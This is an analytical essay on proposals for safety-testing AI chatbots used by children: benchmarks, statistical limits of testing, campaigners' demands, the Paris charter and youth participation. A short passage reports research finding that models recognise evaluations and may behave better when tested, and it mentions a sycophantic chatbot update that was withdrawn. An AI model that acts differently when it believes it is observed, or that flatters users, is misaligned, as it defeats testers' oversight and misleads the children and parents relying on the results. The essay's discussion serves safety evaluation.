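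The third rule is harder to follow than it sounds. A 13-year-old who writes that she cried after a fight with a friend is showing signs of distress. If the chatbot ends the conversation and gives her a helpline number every time, she will soon learn not to mention her feelings. It would be better for the chatbot to stop any other activity, such as a role play, and keep talking to her until she reaches a person. Guterres did not say which response he meant. Companies also can't supply the human support on their own, since many places have no overnight helpline.

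### Design, assessment, testing and approval

Debates about the first rule mix up four terms. Suppose a company is building a homework chatbot for 12-year-olds.

Safety by design means that engineers build protections into an AI system from the start. They might leave out the messages that some companion apps use to make users feel guilty for leaving, and set the chatbot not to keep personal remarks unless a parent decides otherwise.

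A child rights impact assessment covers rights such as privacy and education as well as safety. It might show that a chatbot works badly in a minority language, or that a strict filter would stop a pupil from reading about a genocide for a history essay.

In child-specific safety testing, testers talk to a chatbot as children would and count how often it responds badly. For example, it may do a 12-year-old's homework for her, or miss a remark about self-harm in the middle of a question about fractions.

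Prior approval means that the company may not release the chatbot until someone else, usually a regulator, gives permission.

A company can design, assess and test a product by itself and then release it whatever the results. Only a requirement for prior approval lets an outsider stop the release. Guterres asked for testing with "independent oversight", which goes beyond self-assessment, but he did not say that the overseer must be able to block a release.

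### The comparison with medicines and toys

Guterres defended the first rule by comparing AI with medicines and toys. His premises are that children get medicines and toys only after safety tests, that they got AI without any, and that AI is similar enough to those products to need testing too.

The premise that medicines and toys must be proven safe before sale is only roughly true. Regulators approve a medicine when its benefits for a stated use outweigh its risks, which is less than proof of safety. Doctors may then prescribe it "off-label", for other uses or ages. *Trends in Off-Label Drug Use in Ambulatory Settings* (Hoon and colleagues, 2019) found that American doctors ordered at least one drug off-label at 18.5 per cent of children's visits. Toy makers test samples of each model. The United States requires an accredited laboratory to do the testing, but in the EU a manufacturer that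 follows the European standards can usually assess its own toys.

Toy tests also look mostly for physical dangers such as small parts and toxic paint, so a talking toy could pass them whatever it says to children. In 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots, and a teddy bear told its testers where to find knives and talked to them about sex.

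The claim that nobody tested AI for children is slightly exaggerated. UNICEF published draft guidance on AI and children in 2020, and the big developers tested their chatbots before release. But such evaluations have mostly focused on adults, according to *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025), a set of tests from the University of Texas at Austin.

Most of the disagreement is over whether AI is similar enough to medicines to be tested like them. Chatbots differ from medicines in at least three ways that matter for testing.

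Chatbots are harder to test than medicines because they are general-purpose. A medicine has a stated use and dose, while a chatbot might help a girl with fractions and later discuss her parents' divorce. Good results on fractions are little evidence that it will discuss the divorce safely. A common reply is to require approval only for products aimed at children, which have fewer uses to test. This would exclude the general-purpose chatbots that most of the children in the surveys and lawsuits were using.

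Unlike a medicine, a chatbot can change after release. OpenAI's own tests of an overly agreeable update to GPT-4o had looked good, but the company withdrew the update within days of releasing it because users noticed the problem. This suggests that companies should repeat the tests after each substantial update and then monitor real conversations. Monitoring reduces children's privacy, since software, and sometimes people, must look at what they wrote in confidence.

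A chatbot's effects, like a medicine's, depend on the user. But a chatbot's reply can depend on everything a child has told it, so after a month two children may in effect be using different products. Staged release helps with this. If a company first opens a chatbot to 10,000 older teenagers and each has 20 conversations, it can learn from 200,000 real conversations before younger children join. One objection is that this makes those teenagers guinea pigs, which Guterres said no child should be. Drug companies face the same problem when they run trials on children, and they address it with consent, ethics committees and a rule for stopping early. A staged release could include all of these safeguards, though most software launches have none.

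The comparison with medicine therefore holds, but it supports continued checks after release as well as a test beforehand, because no single test settles whether a product is safe. Medicine regulators keep collecting reports of side effects for as long as a drug is on sale, and can withdraw it. The equivalent for AI would be testing before release, monitoring afterwards and a power to recall the product.

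### How testers play the child

Testers can't ethically put real children into dangerous conversations, so they usually simulate the children. *Safe-Child-LLM* does this in the simplest way, with 200 provocative prompts divided between ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. Human annotators grade each answer from 0 to 5 on how well the model refuses.

Children ask follow-up questions, and a chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) therefore tests chatbots in five-turn conversations with a language model that plays a child aged 7 to 11. The testers give this model a scenario, the child's goal and the conversation so far, and tell it to write only the child's next message.

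The method works only if the actor is willing to play the part and sounds like a child. None of the 500 actor messages checked was a refusal. Three people rated 100 of its questions and judged 70 per cent clearly childlike, 26 per cent slightly off and 4 per cent not childlike at all. That is good enough to be useful, but raters can judge only whether a line sounds like a child, not whether a real nine-year-old in that situation would have said it. A five-turn conversation is also very short compared with the months over which a child may become attached to a companion.

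The testers then have to grade the answers. Experts such as child psychologists are the best judges, but they are slow and expensive. *CAREBench* (2026) instead uses a panel of language models, adjusted so that its ratings agree with people's. It measures the share of answers that the panel rates unacceptable. To be acceptable, an answer must identify the risk to a child in the prompt and then refuse, calm the situation or redirect the conversation.

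This is a better standard than refusal alone. If a boy writes that he wants to hurt himself, a flat refusal to discuss it could be one of the worst answers. A benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) that rewards refusal gives the best score to a chatbot that refuses everything, including a 12-year-old's questions about puberty. A good test should include many harmless questions that the chatbot ought to answer.

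A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell test transcripts from real conversations far more often than chance. A model may easily recognise a test in which the simulated child always gets to the dangerous question within five turns.

### What the benchmarks have found

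Benchmarks so far have all found gaps in models' safety, but almost all their other results differ because each benchmark defines failure differently. *Safe-Child-LLM* found critical safety deficiencies in a group of models that included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A year later, *CAREBench* found consequential gaps in every leading model it covered. It includes prompts in which the user is a child and prompts in which an adult wants help to harm a child. A company could do well on one kind and badly on the other, so anyone relying on a single failure rate needs to see it broken down by type of prompt.

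The clearest evidence that children need separate tests comes from Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*. They simulated children at four stages of development in 1,200 conversations of several turns each. Models performed up to 11.5 per cent worse with the youngest simulated children than on standard baselines. Even this worst case is not an enormous drop, but it shows that a good result with adults may not carry over to a six-year-old. Murali and colleagues checked their simulated children against CHILDES, an archive of real children's speech. That check gives the simulations some support, although children talking to their parents may not sound much like children typing to a machine.

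CCDH, the campaign group that wants the EU to cover all chatbots, published a much more alarming figure in August 2025. Its researchers wrote 60 harmful prompts for imaginary 13-year-olds, sent each one to OpenAI's model 20 times, and judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 answers harmful. But they used the interface for software developers rather than a teenager's account, so the figure doesn't measure what a child using the app would have seen. OpenAI has also since replaced the model they tested.

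Most of these benchmarks have the same limitation, because they test models rather than the products children use. A product adds its own instructions, filters, memory and age settings, any of which can make the model safer or more dangerous. Brewster and colleagues tested products with simulated health crises, and the gap they found between general assistants and companion chatbots is far larger than the 11.5 per cent difference between age groups. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the finished product.

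### What a clean result proves

If a company runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no failures, that is a good result, but it proves less than most people would guess.

Let p be the share of conversations in which the chatbot fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Statisticians conventionally ask how large p could be before a clean result would have less than a 5 per cent chance of happening:

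(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, p is about 0.001, so the company can be 95 per cent confident that the chatbot fails in no more than 1,000 of every million similar conversations. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The company would need 3 million test conversations without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

Even a failure rate of 1,000 per million conversations can affect many people when a product is widely used. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week, of all ages, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation, a chatbot with that failure rate would fail about 1,200 of them a week. A child who had 300 conversations a year would have a 26 per cent chance of encountering at least one failure in that year, if failures were independent.

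The 3/n rule also assumes ideal tests, and real ones fall short in ways that nearly always make the limit worse:

- Repeated tests may not be independent. If the 3,000 conversations are 15 repeats of 200 scenarios, and the chatbot behaves the same way each time it meets a scenario, the company has really run 200 tests. The limit rises to 15,000 per million.
- The grader may miss failures. If it catches only four in five, the limit rises from 1,000 to 1,250 per million.
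- The tests may not resemble real use. If no simulated child writes in slang or in Tigrinya, the result says nothing about children who do.

Companies can learn much more from the same number of tests by focusing them on dangerous situations. Suppose that one in 1,000 conversations with children involves a crisis. Only about three of 3,000 ordinary test conversations would then involve one. If the company instead simulates a crisis in all 3,000 tests and finds no failures, it can conclude that the chatbot mishandles at most one in 1,000 crises, or about one in a million conversations overall. It would still need other tests for other dangers, such as dependence.

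Medicine, which Guterres held up as a model, has the same problem with rare harms. In 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, after about 10,000 babies had received it in trials. Through monitoring, doctors found within about a year that it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one baby in 10,000, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 1999. Companies then tested the next two vaccines against the virus in larger trials, each with more than 60,000 babies.

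### The limits on testing for abuse images

The pledge's second rule is the hardest to test directly. In many countries, making or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime even if AI produced it and the person only wanted to check a safeguard. If the safeguard failed, the tester might have committed an offence. US federal law had no general exception for safety testing in 2025. That November, the British government proposed to let authorised developers and child protection bodies run such tests under strict conditions.

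This is a sensible compromise, since an open exception would give offenders an excuse. Companies without authorisation can still remove known abuse material from their training data and check that their reporting systems work. But the rule with the widest support is also the hardest for the public to verify, because outsiders who cannot legally test a product must rely on the company's claims.

### What campaigners asked for and what governments planned

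Campaigners had published their own demands before Guterres spoke. Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) reported on 6 July that more than 50 organisations and experts wanted governments to adopt ten measures. 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group based in Britain, coordinated the statement. The group's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* puts the number of supporters at 100 organisations, and its later *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* puts it at more than 120 organisations and experts, probably because more signed during the week.

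The full text appears in CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*. Its main demand is "precertification", under which companies would have to show that any system affecting children respects their rights and is safe before it goes on sale. The other nine measures are:

- a ban on manipulative design and other exploitation of children, including the use of their images and voices to train AI without proper consent;
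- liability for companies whose products infringe children's rights;
- an end to unlawful surveillance, particularly in shops, schools and care;
- oversight by regulators throughout a system's life;
- no loopholes for particular countries or types of AI;
- explanations that children can understand;
- prompt remedies for children who come to harm;
- a part for children in the design and governance of AI;
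- teaching about what AI can and cannot do.

Save the Children says these measures would put existing commitments into effect rather than create new obligations. That is a fair reading of the Convention's general duties, but precertification would be new to the companies. The statement also doesn't name a body to issue the certificates or a standard for products to meet. To apply the principle of "independently shown to be safe", someone has to decide how large n must be in the 3/n limit.

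The coalition that governments launched in Geneva on 7 July took up some of this. UN News listed 17 founding countries, and the French Foreign Ministry listed 18, adding Malta. Neither list included the United States, China or Britain. The Department of Global Communications, which published the August brief, is one of the coalition's founding UN members, so it is also helping to address the problem it described. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that members promised practical guidance and shared evidence.

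On 22 September, during the General Assembly in New York, the coalition presented a plan for 2026 and 2027. By then France, Spain, Kenya and Australia were its co-chairs, and 26 states and eight UN entities supported the plan, according to *Lancement de la feuille de route de la coalition pour les droits* (2026), from the Élysée, the French president's office. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026) describes the plan's contents in *딥페이크서 아이들 지키자"⋯유엔서 '아동용 AI 출시 전 점검' 논의*. The table compares the plan with the campaigners' statement.

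| | Campaigners' statement, July | Coalition's plan, September |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that would need approval | Any that affect children | Services that claim to help children |
| How and when | By law, before a product goes on sale | As a long-term aim, with a voluntary scheme first |
| Measuring the effects | Impact assessments by companies | Common criteria for judging how AI affects children |
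| Outside researchers | No specific right of access | Developers open their models and related material to them |

The campaigners' version covers far more products than the coalition's. Under the coalition's plan, a reading tutor for seven-year-olds might eventually need approval, while a general-purpose chatbot sold without promises about children would not. The plan could discourage companies from making products for children, because they could avoid approval by selling the same chatbot to everyone. It would be better to base the requirement on who actually uses a product, as Brazil does with its duties to minors.

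The coalition's plan is stronger on evidence, however. Common criteria would let parents and regulators compare chatbots, which is hard with today's benchmarks. Access for researchers would let people outside the company run the tests. An approval system needs both to work, so it makes some sense to start with them, provided that governments then set up the approval system.

### What came of it in Paris

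The coalition had promised to unveil its voluntary scheme at the Paris Peace Forum in November. President Emmanuel Macron raised expectations the day before by calling for a ban on AI that puts children at risk, Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports. Speakers told the forum that children must never be exposed to untested models, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026).

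The French presidency published the resulting charter, the *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), on 10 November. Three of its five parts deal with research: a joint commitment to independent research, and annexes on how to organise it and how to evaluate and publish the results. The other two are a preamble and a set of common principles.

Accounts differ on what the charter requires before release. The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) reports concrete commitments to ensure that companies test and evaluate AI tools meant for children beforehand. Le Courrier de France's *Enfants et IA* (2026) reports that Macron had announced "pre-certification" on 9 November, but that the word "certification" is not in the charter, which leaves testing to the companies "where relevant". An AI system writes all of that newspaper's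 articles, so its account needs checking against the charter's text. If it is right, the signatories accepted testing but did not agree that anyone other than the companies could refuse approval.

OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* confirms that the company signed the charter and pledged $2 million to the coalition's scientific network. Research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish their findings even if they are negative or inconclusive. These safeguards matter because researchers who depend on a company for money or data may hesitate to embarrass it. They are also the most definite commitments to come out of Paris. The charter is specifically about children, unlike the three general promises on AI safety that companies made in the autumn, and signing it is the closest any company is known to have come to signing Guterres's pledge.

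The charter is easy to confuse with other texts and groups from the same forum. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026), released the same day, covers children's lives much more broadly, from nutrition to schooling. The forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)* describes an older alliance that includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and nine governments, and that also wants guidelines for AI products that children use. A company could belong to all of these without having promised to let an outsider block a release.

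### Objections to mandatory proof

One objection is cost. If a simulated conversation with automatic grading costs 20 cents and an expert charges $10 to read one, a run of 3,000 conversations would cost $600, plus $30,000 if experts read them all. Almost any company that sells an app could afford the $600, and most could afford to have experts check a sample. Three million conversations would cost $600,000, plus $30 million for experts to read them all. Cost is therefore a good reason not to demand proof that failures are rarer than one in a million, but it doesn't justify refusing to test at all.

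Small developers have a better complaint, because many of them build on a large company's model and it seems wasteful to test the same model hundreds of times. But they can't rely on the large company's results alone, because a few lines of instructions can make a careful assistant act like a jealous girlfriend. A reasonable rule would let them reuse the results for whatever they haven't changed and test only the rest. A public body could also run the tests for them. In *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (June 2026), OpenAI called for an international institute on young people's AI safety, which could do this work as long as the companies it tests don't control its budget.

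Safety is hardest to prove for open-weight models, because their developers publish the model itself and anyone can download it, run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor conversations with those copies or recall them. Certifying the original would do little to show that an altered copy is safe, and no regulator could approve every copy.

Open models also have advantages for children. A school can run one on its own computers, so pupils' conversations never leave the building, and researchers can test it without asking the company for permission. An unaltered copy also stays the same after release, like a medicine and unlike ChatGPT. The most practical rule would require whoever offers a service to children to test it, whether or not the model it uses is open. That would cover companion apps built on open models, but it wouldn't cover a 15-year-old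 who downloads a model at home, and probably no rule on testing can.

The last objection is that children miss the benefits of AI while they wait for it to be approved. OpenAI argues that safe AI can bring personalised learning to children who have little help, and the results from Nigeria suggest that this is possible. A year's wait could deprive a pupil of a year of better teaching, and companies replace their models so often that the approved version might be out of date by then. Campaigners who compare AI with medicine should take this objection seriously, because delays in approving a good drug also hurt people.

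But the delay need not be the same for every use. A regulator could allow the release of a maths tutor once its developer had published its own tests, and require outside approval only for the uses most likely to do serious harm, such as open-ended companionship. Most children would then get help with their homework almost at once.

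## Giving young people a part in the decisions

Children have a legal claim to a say in deciding which AI products are dangerous enough to need outside approval. Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives any child who can form views the right to express them freely in all matters that affect the child. Adults must give those views "due weight", according to the child's age and maturity.

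This right is the best legal support for the department's view that protecting young people and including them are compatible. A regulator can include young people by hearing them before it decides, and protect them through what it decides. For example, it can listen to teenagers who oppose a limit on chatbots, take their reasons seriously and still impose the limit. The Convention allows for such cases because Article 3 also makes the child's best interests a primary consideration, and these can differ from the child's wishes.

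Article 12 gives children a right to influence decisions, not to make them. It covers only people under 18, so a 22-year-old at a youth summit has no rights under it. Unlike most children, however, she can usually vote for the legislators who write AI laws.

### Informing, consulting, sharing and voting

"Youth participation" can mean very different amounts of power. Suppose a school is choosing an AI tutor:

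- It informs pupils if it tells them which tutor it has bought and what the software records about them.
- It consults them if it lets them try two tutors and asks which they prefer, but the head teacher decides.
- It shares the decision if pupils and teachers write the requirements together and choose the tutor jointly.
- It gives them a vote if two pupils sit on a nine-member purchasing board, and a veto if the pupils' council can block any purchase.

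A vote can give pupils little influence. Two pupils on a board of nine can lose every vote, and if they see only a finished shortlist, they may have less say than pupils who helped write the requirements.

Most proposals would give young people a role in decisions but not a vote. The *Recommendations on human rights-compliant and ethical use of AI* (2026) from the OSCE, Europe's main regional security organisation, support young people as "co-creators, watchdogs, and decision-shapers". Young people from Asia and the Pacific asked for youth advisory councils, formal roles as delegates and long-term funding, according to CADE's *Asia Pacific Youth IGF issues 2025 Declaration on Meaningful Youth Participation* (2025).

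### The August summit

The Youth and AI Summit on 12 August was partly an attempt to put this into practice. The Bahamas and Dominica helped the International Organization of Youth arrange it, and Pakistan and Tonga took part. UN accounts put attendance at about 600, while a participant writing in UNA Boulder's *Youth Voices at the UN* counted more than 700. The speakers included a 16-year-old high school student, but also adults, among them a 24-year-old doctor, an actor with 25 years' experience and a woman of nearly 85.

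Felipe Paullier, the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Youth Affairs, told the delegates that institutions too often consult young people "in a tokenistic way" at the end of a process. He wanted young people to help choose the priorities at the start. He included the UN in his criticism, saying there had been "just a few young people" in the rooms at the Geneva dialogue in July, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the morning session.

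The summit only partly met his standard. The organisers had consulted young people around the world for three weeks beforehand, but the UN's programme scheduled the presentation of the final document 75 minutes after the session for participants' input began. Speakers from the floor got about 90 seconds each, and the moderator cut many of them off mid-sentence.

The moderator then read out the declaration's 11 articles and asked delegates to raise their hands if they agreed with each one. The United Nations' transcript of the afternoon records no count of hands and no amendments. This is understandable, since hundreds of people can't edit a text together in an afternoon. But Ali Mustafa, the founder of the organising group, had promised a declaration "drafted by you, owned by you", and most delegates' role seems to have been closer to consultation.

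### What the declaration asks for

The moderator called the text a first draft, so the final wording may differ. As read out, it makes these main requests:

- Bodies that make AI policy should include youth representatives with full voting rights, and involve them from an early stage.
- Governments should pay for electricity, internet connections and devices in underserved communities, teach AI literacy at every level of public education, and strengthen data protection.
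- Before anyone deploys a high-impact AI system, governments should require an assessment of its effects on workers.
- Organisations that use AI in areas such as health, education and hiring should check it regularly for bias, and a qualified person should be able to override AI in critical infrastructure.
- Companies should disclose what their AI systems are for and how much energy and water they use, and should join governments in supporting neglected languages.
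- Platforms should have to guard against AI-enabled exploitation, manipulation and risks to mental health "as a condition of their operation".

The request about platforms is the closest to the department's remit. It is also stronger than a voluntary pledge, because a condition of operation implies that somebody can stop a platform that doesn't meet it, though the draft doesn't specify who.

The request for voting rights goes well beyond Article 12. A country could grant it by reserving seats for young people on the board of its AI regulator. Granting it at the UN would be much harder, because only member states vote in the General Assembly and youth delegates in national delegations normally speak for their governments.

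The moderator also called the document a "resolution" adopted by the "assembly", meaning the delegates in the room, not the UN General Assembly. The organisers planned to give the text to the Bahamian mission and try to bring it before the General Assembly. Any member state can propose a resolution there, but other states can rewrite it, and even if adopted it would generally not be binding.

Stan Smith, the Bahamian ambassador, warned the delegates how hard that stage can be. The week before, he had led talks on a UN mandate concerning Indigenous peoples. On Wednesday the countries agreed on much of the text, but on Friday they undid that agreement. One delegate told him privately, "I am only here for my country's position."

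### Jobs and unequal access

Many speakers were worried about work. The International Labour Organization (ILO) classes 6.1 per cent of the jobs that 15- to 29-year-olds hold as highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could change them a great deal. In a report carried by Global Issues, UN News said this could make millions more people unemployed within a few years. CADE is more careful and notes that exposed jobs will not necessarily disappear, since AI may take over only some of the tasks.

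If one in ten of those jobs disappeared, that would be about six in every 1,000 jobs that young people hold. But a count of existing jobs leaves out people who never get hired. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that office work, sales and other traditional first jobs are already declining, and that the ILO sees particular pressure from AI in high-income countries.

Representatives of poorer countries talked more about getting access to AI at all. Tonga asked for reliable connections and AI skills for young people on its outer islands. Jaffar Khan Mandokhail, governor of Pakistan's Balochistan province, said a talented young person in a remote district should have the same chances as anyone else. Philbert Aaron, Dominica's ambassador, said it would be "coercion" if countries had to accept technologies that they had no real part in designing or testing.

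These are good reasons to give small countries more say, but a seat for Tonga's government doesn't give a 15-year-old on an outer island any influence. Some young people also help make AI without having a say in it. A delegate from UNA-USA, an American group that supports the UN, said contractors in the Global South pay workers as little as $2 an hour to label violent material so that models can learn to filter it.

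### What 1,128 children said

5Rights Foundation's *Me & AI* (2026) is better evidence of what children think, because everyone who answered its survey was aged 10 to 17. The UN human rights office and several children's rights groups invited children around the world to take part, and 1,128 from 49 countries did. A reference group of 13 children and young people suggested topics for the survey, discussed the results in two focus groups and helped to write the recommendations. The group's role was closer to sharing a decision than to ordinary consultation, though the recommendations are not binding.

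The best-known result is that 68 per cent worried about "fake information". Save the Children's press release described this as a worry about the "algorithmic amplification" of fake information, but the survey option did not mention algorithms or amplification. A child who chose it might have been thinking of a recommender system, a chatbot's mistakes or a classmate's deepfake. The press release therefore overstates how far the children's answers support one theory of the harm.

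The question asked what worried children most, but they could choose several answers. The percentages add up to 328, so the average child chose about three. Fake information was the most common choice, but the 68 per cent of children who chose it did not necessarily consider it their biggest worry.

The children in the sample also chose to respond, so they may be unusually interested in AI. Suppose an invitation reaches 1,000 children, of whom 300 worry about fake information. If half of the worried children respond but only a tenth of the others do, the survey will get 150 answers from worried children and 70 from the rest. About 68 per cent of respondents will then be worried, compared with 30 per cent of all the children invited.

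UNICEF's survey in ten countries is only an illustration, but it did not rely on volunteers in the same way, and it found that 32 per cent worried about people using AI to spread false information. The two surveys also differed in countries and wording, so self-selection may explain only part of the gap.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* draws on a survey of nearly 54,000 people in 184 countries, but people who choose to join a large survey can be as unusual as those who join a small one. Nominet (2026) is more useful for estimating how common a view is, because its pollsters weighted the answers of 2,018 British children to match the country's population.

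A self-selected survey can still show that a concern exists and suggest questions that adults hadn't thought of. For example, 41 per cent of the children wanted schools and adults to teach them how to rely less on AI, which most courses on using AI leave out. Interviews can do both even better. In *Children's perspectives on their best interests and AI*, Özkul and Vosloo (2025) report that AI came up in consultations in all seven countries, although the research was not specifically about it. This is good evidence that children care about AI, because nobody had given them a list of worries to choose from.

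### When young people reject a protection

Young people often want more protection. More than half of the children in the *Me & AI* survey said AI should never manipulate children or make them addicted, and young people quoted in Daily Guardian's *Filipino youth call for safer AI in digital childhood* complained that age checks were too weak. But they oppose some protections. A student at the New York summit argued that age or school grade alone should not decide who may use AI, as it does in some school bans.

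When teenagers object to a rule, regulators should ask whether the objection is a prediction or a preference. Teenagers who say they would stop confiding in a chatbot that alerted their parents to any mention of suicide are making a prediction. They may know better than the experts whether it is correct, and a small trial could test it.

If teenagers instead say they enjoy talking to a companion until two in the morning, that is a preference. It still deserves some weight, especially from a 17-year-old, but a regulator with good evidence of serious harm could reasonably overrule it. Children can't tell whether anyone listened unless the regulator then explains its decision to them. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says decision-makers should tell children the outcome and explain how their views were considered.

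A veto would be a poor way to include young people in decisions about safety. If a chatbot is harmless fun for 95 pupils in 100 but dangerous for the other five, the majority could easily vote down a protection that the five need. Young people should have more control over matters such as how a safety warning is worded or how a reporting tool works, where they are experts and mistakes are easy to correct.

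### The children who are not in the room

Summit delegates are unlikely to be typical of the children AI harms most. Those who spoke in New York included students at American universities and a participant in a summer programme at Yale. A lonely 13-year-old who depends on a companion chatbot is much less likely to apply for a seat, or to describe the experience in front of hundreds of people.

The difference may have affected the declaration. One of its 11 articles deals specifically with the safety of children and young people, and none mentions companion chatbots or sexual deepfakes by name. The moderator told delegates that "each and every voice" had gone into the text, but no consultation could include every voice.

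Organisers can reach more of the children at risk if they go to them. For a 2021 survey, the Children's Commissioner for England sent questionnaires to mental health hospitals, youth custody, children's homes and groups for young carers, and made an easy-read version. The survey received more than 550,000 responses, equivalent to nearly 6 per cent of the country's 4- to 17-year-olds. These children also chose whether to answer, but the Commissioner's office could hear from groups that a summit would probably miss.

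Some children are too ill or too frightened to answer a survey. Helpline workers and doctors can describe what these children tell them, leaving out identifying details. This second-hand evidence can't replace a child's own account, but it is better than assuming that a confident university student can speak for these children.

### Whether youth advice has changed anything

Many organisations now have youth advisers, including the ITU, whose secretary-general has a Youth Advisory Board. It is much harder to show that such advisers have changed a product or a rule.

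Yugratna Srivastava spoke at the summit for the Major Group for Children and Youth, through which more than 20,000 youth organisations take part in UN processes. She said the Global Digital Compact's language on children and mental health resulted from long-term campaigning by young people. She may be right, but this is the movement's own account, and children's charities were also lobbying the UN. 5Rights also says its work has inspired scores of design changes, but that work includes research and lobbying by adult staff, so the claim doesn't show what its youth advisers achieved.

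Srivastava's best example is the campaign that Pacific law students began in 2019 for the International Court of Justice to give an opinion on states' climate duties. Vanuatu's government took up the idea, the General Assembly requested the opinion in 2023, and the court delivered it in 2025. The students were adults running a campaign, not members of an advisory board, but they clearly influenced international law. They had one precise request and a government willing to spend years on it. The AI declaration has support from the Bahamas, but its requests are far broader.

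Companies could make a youth board's influence much easier to judge by publishing the draft decision, the board's advice and the final decision. If the draft lets a chatbot remember teenagers' conversations by default, the board objects, and the company changes the default, the board probably made a difference. A company could still fake this influence by adding a bad idea to the draft for the board to remove, but a public record would be better evidence than a publicity photo of the board with the chief executive. UNICEF's *From Children's Voices to Action*, a paper led by young people, similarly recommends scorecards and decision-tracking that let children see what happened to their proposals.

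### Threats to young activists

Some young people stay out of public debate because taking part is dangerous. UN News reports that the department's brief identifies online harassment and surveillance as risks to organisers of youth movements, who are often young women or members of minorities. UNRIC also lists disinformation, coordinated attacks and censorship, and says the targets include movements on climate change, human rights and corruption.

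A coordinated attack can silence someone without government help. Hundreds of accounts might report a 17-year-old's video as abusive, so that the platform's software removes it, while others send her threats or post her address. Plan International, a children's charity, surveyed 14,000 girls and young women in 22 countries in 2020, and 58 per cent reported online harassment. Some had cut back on using the platform or left it. The survey covered girls in general, so it doesn't show how much more harassment activists face.

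Surveillance can deter people even when nobody acts on it. A student who thinks officials are reading her group's messages may leave the group. Some measures to protect children could make this worse. For example, an age check that keeps a copy of each user's identity card would make it easier to find out who runs an anonymous account.

Public consultations can expose young people too. The summit's moderator gave speakers' full names and organisations during a live broadcast, and the UN published the transcript. Most of the speakers probably wanted credit for their ideas, but a teenager who criticised her own government on such a broadcast could put herself or her family at risk. The *Me & AI* survey collected no identifying information, and its report gives only the first names and countries of the reference group's members.

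Anonymous evidence can be faked. A company or government could easily use generative AI to invent hundreds of teenagers who agree with it. A youth organisation that knows the witnesses could vouch for them without publishing their names, if it can keep its records safe.
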